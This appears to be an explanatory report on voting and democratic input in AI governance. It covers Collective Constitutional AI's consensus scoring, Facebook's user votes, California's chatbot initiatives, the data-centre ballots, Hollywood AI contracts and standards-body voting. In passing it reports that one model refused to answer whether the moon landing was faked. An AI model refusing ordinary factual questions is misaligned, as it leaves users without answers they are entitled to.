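The organisers could have kept every statement that most people supported. To protect minorities, they used a score called group-aware consensus instead. Software first placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who voted alike were close together, and then divided them into groups. It found two. For each statement s, the score multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees:

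GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

With more groups, the formula multiplies together one such chance per group. The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has nobody who agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. The next table uses the group sizes that Huang and colleagues report, but its percentages are invented.

| Statement | Group A agrees (708 people) | Group B agrees (386 people) | All participants who agree | Score |
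|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Third | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |

The first statement is more popular than the second overall but has a lower score, because group B is lukewarm about it. The size of a group makes no difference to the score, so 386 people can hold back a statement as effectively as 708. (The two groups add up to 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated number of participants. The paper does not explain the difference.)

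The organisers then set the cutoff score by matching the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, because a constitution of similar length was less likely to disrupt training. They counted 95 separate ideas in the existing constitution, split the statements into ideas too, and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest score among the chosen statements was 0.723. If the existing constitution had been longer, they would have included statements with weaker agreement.

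The cutoff score of 0.723 is hard to reach. A statement needs 85 per cent agreement in each group if both agree equally, or 72 per cent in one group if the other is unanimous. A vote to pass counts against a statement as much as a vote to disagree. More than half of the 275 statements missed the cutoff.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The objection understates the protection for the two groups, since each could block a statement that the other supported unanimously, but it holds for smaller minorities. If 50 members of group B reject a statement and the other 336 accept it, agreement in group B is still 87 per cent. With 95 per cent agreement in group A, the score is 0.83 and the statement passes.

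The score also provides no answer to questions that divide the groups. If one group wants the model to put marginalised communities first and the other wants it to treat everyone identically, both statements fail and the constitution contains neither. The model must still answer when a user raises the subject, so its response depends on its other principles and the rest of its training. This leaves disputed questions to choices the developer has made, whereas a supermajority rule would keep the status quo.

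Huang and colleagues emphasise that they found little polarisation. Their polarisation index is one minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree. Its median was 0.25, the value for a statement with, for example, 80 per cent in favour, 5 per cent against and 15 per cent passing. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be honest, respectful and helpful all at once. Participants did not vote on which principle should give way when two conflict, and the researchers left such conflicts to the model. They acknowledge that choosing between principles needs much more human input, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it.

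### Training on the public's constitution

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a constitution of 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023). About half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tends to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

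The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, so differences in behaviour should come from the principles.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6.0 | 8.0 |
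| Harmlessness score from human raters | 0.0 | 22.0 |

The small gaps in the first three rows could be due to chance. The researchers call the 22-point difference in harmlessness only just significant. It is small in practice, since on this type of scale it implies that raters would prefer one model about 53 per cent of the time. It is also unclear which model was less harmful, because the measure is called harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its results table.

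The public model showed less social bias than the model with Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, which covers characteristics such as disability. It also answered some questions the other model avoided. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

On political opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles on impartiality. A voter may hold firm views on abortion and still want a chatbot to give no opinion on it, so training a model on rules the public has voted for is different from training it to share the public's opinions.

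None of these tests directly measures whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not examined how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. If a law required developers to adopt the outcome of a vote, inspectors would need such a measure to check compliance.

### Whether the votes gave the public any power

The table sets out who controlled each stage of the trials.

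| Trial | Who chose the questions | Who could reject the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants | OpenAI offered a list; teams could write their own | OpenAI | OpenAI set up a team to work on public input |
| Inclusive.AI | Researchers, from OpenAI's list; options came from discussions | OpenAI | The votes did not bind OpenAI to change DALL·E |
| Political video | Researchers; options came from pilot studies | The model's developer | The votes did not bind OpenAI to change GPT-4 |
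| Collective Constitutional AI | Organisers and participants wrote statements; organisers moderated them | Anthropic | The researchers trained an experimental model |

Critics argue that exercises like these make a company's decisions look democratic while leaving the company in charge. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation Popvox, who says that a process is not democratic unless it is binding, and that without anything at stake it is merely "market research". Many of the teams they interviewed thought OpenAI had little interest in the teams' final results, and some suspected it already had a plan. When the article appeared in May 2025, OpenAI had not given Moats and Ganguly a clear account of how it would use public input.

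Most of the teams interviewed were happy with the programme and said OpenAI did not try to steer their work once it had funded them. Moats and Ganguly criticise the arrangement because it allows a company to ignore results it dislikes, though they do not doubt the good intentions of the staff involved. They also fear that companies could use such exercises to prevent regulation.

The satisfaction scores in the Inclusive.AI experiment give this worry some support. About 81 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that their contributions would be used appropriately in designing the model, although OpenAI had not committed to using them. One blind participant doubted this, suggesting that developers might give in to commercial pressure or think that meeting disabled people's needs was too much work. But most people's confidence did not depend on having formal power. A company could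 therefore get good ratings for a consultation it later ignored, so participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a process is legitimate.

OpenAI anticipated the objection in its 2023 announcement, where it listed "participation washing" among the dangers and described the grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. The company presented them as a step towards tools that could inform its decisions more directly. That is a reasonable defence of a first pilot, since it would be rash to let a few hundred people using an untested procedure set binding rules for a product used around the world. The defence weakens with each further round that leaves the company just as free to disregard the outcome.

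Huang and colleagues say they take seriously the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy, and they avoid claiming that their participants speak for the American public. They also warn that their method does not cover decisions about how an AI company is run, and that treating it as suitable for those decisions would be harmful.

In their trial, the model trained on public principles nevertheless performed as well on knowledge and mathematics tests as the model trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic therefore cannot use a large loss of capability as an excuse for ignoring the public. The organisers also released the anonymised votes and their code, so outsiders can check the scores or see what a different cutoff would have done. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly argues that the public can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than the scattered choices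 of paid annotators. Critics can hold a company to what it has published, but the company does not have to respond.

The public's influence also depends on who sets the agenda. Moats and Ganguly point out that nearly all the grant teams asked for rules about how a chatbot should behave, and one team told them that OpenAI preferred statements in that form. The teams could instead have asked people what problems they had with AI, as Moats and Ganguly did with a small group of teachers in Kolkata who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about culturally inappropriate examples, but these did not trouble the teachers. One worried instead that if schools across the country used the same tool, its questions would become similar enough for pupils to predict. A ballot the researchers wrote beforehand would probably have missed this concern. An open discussion also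 allows people to conclude that they do not need AI for the task at all, an option none of these ballots offered.

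## Votes by platform users and by citizens

The AI companies in the trials could ignore the votes. Facebook had gone further in 2009 by promising its users votes that could bind the company. More recently, two organisations in California proposed rival ballot measures on children's use of chatbots, and in 2026 voters in dozens of American communities decided whether developers could build data centres there and how large the centres could be.

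### What Facebook promised in 2009

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left the site. It withdrew the change after 150,000 users formed a protest group, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012).

On 26 February, Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on a document of general principles and on the Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, which would replace the terms of use. The result would be binding if more than 30 per cent of active users voted. Founder Mark Zuckerberg said the company wanted users to "participate meaningfully in our policies and our future".

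Facebook would put later changes to a vote only if they drew more than 7,000 comments, as Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* reported at the time. Facebook also kept decisions about the timing and launch of products outside the system, provided they were consistent with the two documents. If an AI company copied this arrangement, its users could vote on the usage policy but not on whether to release a new model.

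### The three votes

Facebook held three votes before abolishing the system. In the next table, the turnout and the number of votes needed are calculated from the number of users at the time.

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Votes needed to bind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million | 74% for the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | More than 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for the existing terms |
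| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1.06 billion | 0.06% | 318 million | 88% for the existing terms |

In the first vote, users chose between the old terms and the new ones. Facebook translated the documents, put a message on users' home pages and ran advertisements, according to its statement in Consumerist's *Facebook Voting Has Ended; New Terms Being Considered Despite Small Turnout* (2009). MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009) reports 60 million ad impressions, less than one for every three users.

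Turnout was still about a hundredth of the 30 per cent that the rule required. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* attributed this to the subject of the vote, since the old and new terms overlapped so much that a voter needed about an hour to work out the differences. Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result, which favoured the terms it had proposed. It also said it would consider a lower threshold for later votes (Associated Press, 2009), but the rule was unchanged three years later.

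Most later changes never reached a ballot. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, found that only two of the eleven proposals subject to the comment rule attracted the 7,000 comments needed for a vote. The first did so in 2012 with the help of a website set up by the privacy activist Max Schrems. Facebook cut the comment period for some proposals from 30 days to 14 or 7.

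In a June 2012 vote, 297,883 people chose to keep Facebook's existing governing documents. Facebook adopted its changes anyway because turnout was below 30 per cent, according to its statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. When it opened the vote, the company said it would review the voting system. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage, the Facebook vice president responsible for public policy, argued that regulators now held the company to account in ways they had not in 2009. For example, Facebook had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

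Facebook announced its final proposal on 21 November 2012, as Americans were leaving for Thanksgiving. It combined new message filters, the use of people's Instagram data in their Facebook profiles, and an end to voting. Users had to accept or reject the whole package, so someone who liked the filters but wanted to keep the vote could not choose both.

Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 supported the changes. EPIC, a privacy group, had already asked Facebook to withdraw the proposal. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage), Facebook said that the result was advisory and that it would adopt the changes the same day. Users could still comment on later proposals, but they could no longer force a vote.

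Facebook justified abolishing the vote partly by complaining that commenters put quantity over quality. The complaint was fair for many comments, since campaigners had supplied text for others to paste. But Facebook decided whether to hold a vote by the number of comments, regardless of their content, so pasting was a sensible way to get one.

### What the turnout threshold did

Facebook's user vote in December 2012 would have needed about 475 times as many voters, or 317 million more, to be binding. Turnout would have been too low even for a threshold of 0.1 per cent of users, or 1.06 million votes.

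A turnout threshold in a referendum usually protects the status quo, because the existing rule stays in force if too few people vote. Under Facebook's threshold, the company could instead replace the existing rule with its own proposal if too few users voted, so those who didn't vote in effect left the choice to Facebook.

A threshold of this kind also rewards people for not voting. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, of whom 220 want to keep the old terms, 90 want the company's new ones and the rest don't vote. If all 310 vote, turnout passes 30 per cent and the old terms win. If the 90 don't vote, turnout is only 22 per cent and the company adopts the new terms. Organisers can remove this incentive by setting a minimum vote for the winning side instead of a minimum turnout. If the result were binding once one side had votes from 15 per cent of all users, the 220 would win whether or not the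 90 voted.

Facebook also controlled how strictly the threshold applied. It waived the threshold in 2009, when voters agreed with the company, and enforced it twice in 2012, when they disagreed. In all three cases, Facebook adopted the documents it had proposed.

Observers disagree about whether low turnout meant that users didn't care. Schrage says Facebook made substantial efforts to reach people by email and through their news feeds. Dash (2012), in *Facebook makes it official*, called the votes "sham elections" and said the company never promoted them to users, which is too strong, at least for 2009. Some users told Facebook that its email about the last vote had gone to a spam folder or that they had found it after voting closed. Engelmann and colleagues point to an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, in which messages about friends who had voted raised turnout in the 2010 US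 congressional elections. Facebook did not use this method for its own ballots.

Better publicity would probably have raised turnout, but hardly to 318 million. Facebook reasonably objected that a self-selected 0.06 per cent of its users should not decide for a billion others. That supports using a different procedure rather than leaving the decision to the company. Facebook could have drawn a random sample of 1,000 users and paid them to study the changes. If they had all taken part, their vote would have been within about three percentage points of how all users would have voted after the same study.

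Comments may have had slightly more influence than votes. Facebook said in June 2012 that it had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Before the final vote, it clarified its wording on sharing information with affiliated companies. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that comments had little or no apparent influence on Facebook's decisions. Both accounts could be true if the company was willing to revise its wording but not its plans.

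### California's rival chatbot measures

Californians can pass laws directly through ballot initiatives. If supporters of a proposed law collect enough signatures, it goes on the ballot and needs a simple majority to pass. In October 2025 Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed an initiative on AI chatbots, shortly after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with similar provisions. OpenAI filed its own initiative in December.

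The two initiatives would have permitted quite different things, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* and the news organisation CalMatters. Common Sense Media's initiative would have barred minors from some chatbots, including those capable of sexually explicit conversation. It would also have set damages for harm that chatbots or social media caused, restricted the sale of children's data and banned smartphones during the school day.

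OpenAI's initiative would have let minors keep using companion chatbots, provided the chatbot told them it was AI and its developer had a procedure to prevent it from encouraging suicide or self-harm. It would also have required developers to report each year on how they detected and responded to suicidal thoughts among users. CalMatters noted that these requirements largely repeated a law Newsom had signed in October.

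Each proposal needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot, which would cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, report that 19 per cent of the 2,152 initiatives submitted since 1911 reached the ballot and that voters passed 35 per cent of those, or about one in fifteen of all those submitted.

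The expense gives wealthy sponsors an advantage in setting the agenda. Of three other AI initiatives filed that year, one came much closer to a rule for frontier AI. It would have created a commission that could license AI companies and block them from expanding their models' capabilities. Another would have let a new board reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and its backers asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money in an open letter.

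### How the measure with more yes votes can be the wrong one

The initiatives from Common Sense Media and OpenAI each contained a clause that, if both passed, would put the one with more yes votes into effect and void the other. This is approval voting between the two measures, except that the winner also needs a majority.

The clause can defeat the measure that a majority prefers. In the next table, measure A is stricter than measure B, and the percentages are invented.

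| Voters | Vote on A | Vote on B | Preferred measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Yes | Yes | A |
| 7% | Yes | No | A |
| 10% | No | Yes | B |
| 38% | No | No | Not known |
| Total yes votes | 52% | 55% | |

Both measures pass, and B takes effect by 55 per cent to 52. But 52 per cent of voters prefer A to B and to having neither measure, and they are a majority even if everyone who rejected both measures prefers B. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the clause voids it.

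B wins because 45 per cent of voters approve it as their second choice. They could save A if enough of them voted no on B to cut its support by at least four percentage points, to 51 per cent or less. But this tactic is risky if supporters of both measures use it. Suppose 30 per cent of voters prefer A but would accept B, another 30 per cent prefer B but would accept A, and 40 per cent reject both. If everyone in the first two groups votes only for their favourite, each measure gets 30 per cent and both fail, although 60 per cent of voters wanted some new rule.

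The clause also gives an opponent of a strict measure a reason to propose a mild one. It may be easier to win more votes than a popular proposal with one that offends fewer people than to persuade a majority to vote no. CalMatters reports that critics accused OpenAI of filing its initiative to block stronger protections. Organisers could remove most of this advantage by adding a third question on which measure should take effect if both pass. In the example, A would win that question with at least 52 per cent.

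### The merger and the law that followed

Voters never had to choose between the two measures, because OpenAI and Common Sense Media combined them in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) called the resulting Parents & Kids Safe AI Act the country's most comprehensive effort on AI safety for young people. The act required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, and it banned advertising targeted at children. But it dropped the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. The two organisations thus removed a disputed restriction before any voter could express a view on it.

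Much of the criticism concerned how hard the measure would be to change. California's legislature needs voters' approval to amend a law they have passed, unless that law lets the legislature amend it alone. Common Sense Media's original proposal let the legislature amend it by a simple majority, whereas OpenAI's required two thirds. The merged measure also required two thirds, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

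John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that legislators would be unable to respond in a year or two if new dangers appeared. The supermajority requirement would also have made the protections harder to weaken, but Bennett's group thought they were too weak already, arguing that the measure's definition of "severe harms" left out the mental and emotional distress that chatbots can cause.

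State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot law of October 2025, also preferred legislation. He pointed out that the wider public can comment at legislative hearings. He believed the initiative would amend the state constitution. CalMatters reported the same and said it would need 874,641 signatures. Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* (2026) instead lists it as an ordinary state law needing 546,651 signatures, the number LAist also gives.

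In March a coalition of child safety and technology policy groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC (2026), a member of the coalition, said the initiative would limit families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them. Nine days after EPIC announced the letter, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) praised a new bill from Padilla and state assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

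The legislature settled the matter without a public vote, passing the bill as SB 1119, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026), it requires age verification, parental controls, crisis support within the app and limits on advertising to children. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against output such as sexual material, romantic role-play and manipulation that isolates users from friends and family. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that chatbot operators must have independent child safety audits.

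Much of the merged initiative survived in the law, which legislators can later amend without asking voters. OpenAI endorsed the bill in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary). Companies also played a large part in the negotiations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", and Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

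The prospect of a ballot may have made everyone involved more willing to compromise. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election to allow such compromises. But OpenAI also faced lawsuits from at least seven families, which gave it other reasons to accept new rules.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Citizens voted directly on data centres, the buildings that house AI systems. The first such measure passed in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on 7 April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). It requires voter approval for any special tax district worth more than $10 million, and 66 per cent voted in favour. Cities use these districts to finance development, including data centres.

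Many more communities voted on 3 November. The National Law Review (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states and finds that the side favouring limits or new requirements won 40. Other counts differ:

- The tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot listed 45 measures in ten states, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported while counting continued.
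- The Ohio Capital Journal counted 47, of which 44 had gone against data centres and two were undecided, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.
- Ballotpedia counted at least 50 in the whole of 2026 and found that 46 of the 47 decided so far favoured greater limits, as reported by Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*.

The counts probably differ partly because counters define a single measure differently. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, voters rejected four separate zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular sites, each by about 80 per cent. These could be counted as one measure or four.

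In all these counts, only one community went the other way. Voters in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects. Rejecting this extra review was not the same as voting for a data centre.

The winning side usually had a large majority. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters opposed data-centre development, according to Capital B. The share among all Americans could be different, because citizens had proposed more than half of the measures, presumably in places where they expected support.

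### What the measures restrict

The most common rule was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent of voters chose to prohibit larger data centres, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where a gas plant proposed to supply a data centre would have produced 150 megawatts, nearly 77 per cent of voters chose a complete ban on data centres.

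Other communities adopted moratoria, for example of 180 days, or required voter approval for large projects. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

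These rules cover land, water and power, and don't restrict what anyone may do with a model. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that streams films and one that runs a frontier model. Trenton's residents can still use a model that runs in another town, for any purpose its developer allows. The votes show that citizens will make binding decisions about AI infrastructure, but they are only indirect evidence of how the same people would decide on the use of AI in medical advice or surveillance.

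Each of these questions also offered only two answers, so no majority cycle could arise. But a majority might still have preferred another rule to the one that won. Suppose the present rule allows data centres of up to 500 megawatts, and five voters would ideally set the limit at 0, 25, 60, 100 and 400. If each prefers whichever limit is closer to their ideal, a 25-megawatt cap passes by four to one, the same 80 per cent as in Trenton. But three of the five would prefer a cap of 60, the median, to one of 25. Whoever writes the proposal can choose any limit that a majority prefers to the present rule.

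According to the National Law Review, the limits of 20 to 25 megawatts are meant to allow data centres that people consider normal while excluding the very largest. It also reports criticism that such limits are hard to measure and rest on outdated figures for the average facility. A company could respond by building several smaller sites. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already seeking projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their largest sites face delays.

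### Spending and effects

Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigned for the restrictions. Capital B reports the claim without a breakdown of the spending. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the spending did not save the companies and their allies from an almost complete defeat. In California in 2020, by contrast, companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million on Proposition 22, a successful initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. Residents could see the likely effects of a data centre for themselves, including noise and higher electricity bills, which may have made them harder to persuade. People voting on a technical rule about model use would depend more on what campaigners told them.

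The new limits will affect future projects more than existing ones. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. State law often protects existing approvals. The National Law Review notes that owners of finished data centres may benefit, because they will face less competition and could charge higher rents. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce argues that communities with restrictions will lose investment, jobs and tax revenue.

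Further votes on whether to finance or prohibit data centres were due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December. Campaigners in Ohio want a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. They missed the 2026 ballot and are aiming for 2027, according to Henry in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. A statewide vote would impose one limit on every community, including any that would welcome a data centre.

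## Votes by workers, standards bodies and shareholders

Trenton's vote on data centres was open to residents, but in other votes on AI, people qualify through their work, their country's standards body or the shares they own. Hollywood's unions have come closest to a binding vote on which kinds of AI use to allow, because their members ratify contracts that limit what studios may do with AI.

### Hollywood contracts that restrict AI

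The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Their 2023 contract does not ban AI. WGA West's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that a studio may give a writer an unpublished AI-generated script, but it must disclose the script's origin and treat the writer as the first writer instead of paying the lower fee for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to. The two sides did not settle whether training AI on writers' scripts breaks the contract or the law, and the guild kept the right to argue that it does.

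SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and other performers, won rules on informed consent and payment for AI uses in its 2023 contract. Its video-game performers then went on strike for 11 months, mainly over AI, according to The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025). The agreement that ended the strike requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a digital replica of a performer, and lets performers withdraw that consent during a strike, according to Hitmarker (2025).

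Both unions renewed their main contracts in 2026. Studios must now notify the WGA if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. SAG-AFTRA obtained rules on synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated actors not copied from real people. To use one, a producer must show that it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human performer and a digital replica of one, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract doesn't define the phrase. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator.

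Members approved all five contracts by large majorities.

| Contract | In favour | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| WGA, 2023 | 98.9% | 8,525 valid votes |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2023 | 78.3% | 38.15% turnout |
| SAG-AFTRA video games, 2025 | 95.0% | Not disclosed |
| WGA, 2026 | 90.4% | 4,738 votes |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2026 | 91.4% | 19.25% turnout |

The 2023 figures come from WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2023 Tentative Agreement with AMPTP* (2023) and SAG-AFTRA (2023), and the writers' 2026 count comes from WGA West's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026).

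Approval percentages can be misleading on their own. In the SAG-AFTRA votes, approval rose by 13 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, but turnout halved, so the share of all eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30 per cent (78.33 per cent of the 38.15 per cent who voted) to 18 per cent. Among writers, total votes fell by 44 per cent while votes against rose from 90 to 456.

Low turnout is normal in these ballots. In 2023, 41 per cent of eligible Directors Guild members voted on their contract, the highest turnout in any of the guild's ratification votes (DGA, 2023). Unlike Facebook in 2012, the unions treated a majority of votes cast as decisive.

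### What a yes vote on a package means

Members could only accept or reject each contract as a whole. WGA West (2026) summarises the writers' new contract under 13 headings, and the AI section is two sentences long. The health fund gets far more space because it was in financial trouble. The contract is expected to bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions, $280 million of it from the companies. In exchange, members will pay more. They previously paid no premium, and TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal* (2026) puts the new minimum for a single participant at $75 a month.

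A package can pass even if a majority would reject part of it, as in the earlier deal between hospitals, security firms and film studios. Members who dislike the AI clause may still vote yes to get the pay and health provisions.

Members must also consider what would happen if they voted no. Suppose a writer values the package at 10 points and thinks a strike has a 40 per cent chance of winning a package worth 15 and a 60 per cent chance of ending with the same terms. If the hardship of striking takes away 4 points, rejection is worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 8 points, so the writer votes yes. If it takes away only 1 point, rejection is worth 11 and the writer votes no. A writer's vote can therefore depend on their savings, even if their opinion of the AI clause stays the same.

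The results are evidence that members preferred these contracts to more conflict, but weaker evidence that they thought the AI rules were right. The 21.67 per cent of SAG-AFTRA voters who rejected the 2023 contract may have objected to its AI terms, its pay or something else. The union's board had already approved the contract with 86 per cent of the vote and recommended that members vote yes.

Equity, the British performers' union, held a ballot on AI alone. It asked members who worked in film and television whether they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure adequate AI protections". Of those who voted, 99.6 per cent said yes, according to Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*. The trade publication IBC gives turnout as 75.1 per cent of 7,732 eligible members, so about three quarters of the electorate said yes. This is much clearer evidence of how voters felt about AI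 than any of the American votes. But the ballot wasn't binding, and it didn't define "adequate". Members who wanted a complete ban on scanning and members who wanted a fee for it could both vote yes, though the same contract wouldn't satisfy both.

The Hollywood votes also offer some evidence that voted rules can last. The writers' 2026 contract kept all the AI protections from 2023 and added to them. But much of this stability came from the procedure, since members could not propose amendments between contracts and any change needed the studios' agreement. The new contract runs for four years, so the rules should stay fixed until May 2030 even if most writers, or most studios, come to dislike them sooner.

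Audiences, performers outside the union and the companies that build AI models had no vote. The contracts bind the studios as users of AI, but a frontier developer can sell the same model to anyone else on different terms.

### How countries vote on AI standards

Standards bodies decide more technical matters, such as which records an AI provider must keep and how it should check for faults. CEN, one of the two bodies that write most European standards, says in *Enquiry/Formal Vote* that a standard should result from consensus among industry, authorities and civil society. But national standards bodies cast the votes, so a trade union or a developer has to work through the body in its own country, whose position may be a compromise between their views.

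ISO and IEC, the international organisations that share a committee on AI, give each national standards body one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes from countries taking part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons don't count. If only participating countries vote, the second condition is stricter. A result of 20 to 10 meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because a third of the votes are against.

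CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC also take account of population. Under recent editions of their rules, a proposal ordinarily needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the national members voting, and the countries of those in favour must contain at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting.

The two systems can produce opposite results from the same ballots. Suppose ten countries take part in the committee and vote, two with 80 million people each and eight with 10 million each.

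| Countries in favour | Share of countries | Share of population | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight small ones | 80% | 33% | Passes | Fails |
| The two large ones and four small ones | 60% | 83% | Fails | Passes |

ISO and IEC count each country's vote equally, whereas the European rule also takes population into account. The same AI standard could therefore pass in one forum and fail in the other, even if every country voted the same way in both.

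European law also limits who decides. CEN's *Voting policy* has separate approval criteria for accepting a European Commission request for a standard, such as those for the AI Act, for starting the necessary work, and for adopting, revising or withdrawing the standard. CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced special treatment from July 2023 for votes on these decisions by members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The British and Swiss bodies are also members of CEN, but their countries are outside the area. Companies there may sell AI systems in the EU and have to meet the standard, so a country's vote on a rule does not always match its stake in it.

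### From comments to a finished standard

Members vote twice on a draft European standard under the ordinary procedure. They can submit comments with the first vote, called the Enquiry. The technical committee considers the comments and revises the draft, and members then accept or reject the final text in the Formal Vote. A country can therefore support a draft at the Enquiry while asking for changes, then oppose the final text if the committee ignores its comments.

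In October 2025, the two organisations allowed an exception for urgently needed AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the Enquiry is positive, they can skip the Formal Vote and publish, leaving comments for the next version. They describe the measure as exceptional and temporary. Under the exception, a vote of "yes, with comments" can be final consent to the draft as it stands, whereas the comments would ordinarily help to improve the draft before a second vote. A country with a serious objection therefore has more reason to vote no at the Enquiry.

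One of the main standards for the AI Act, EN 18286, seems to have had a Formal Vote anyway. It sets out a quality management system, mainly for providers of what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. Its progress can be followed through official and secondary records:

- CEN submitted the draft to the Enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025).
- The Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue iTeh Standards.
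- CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).
- It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert also records.

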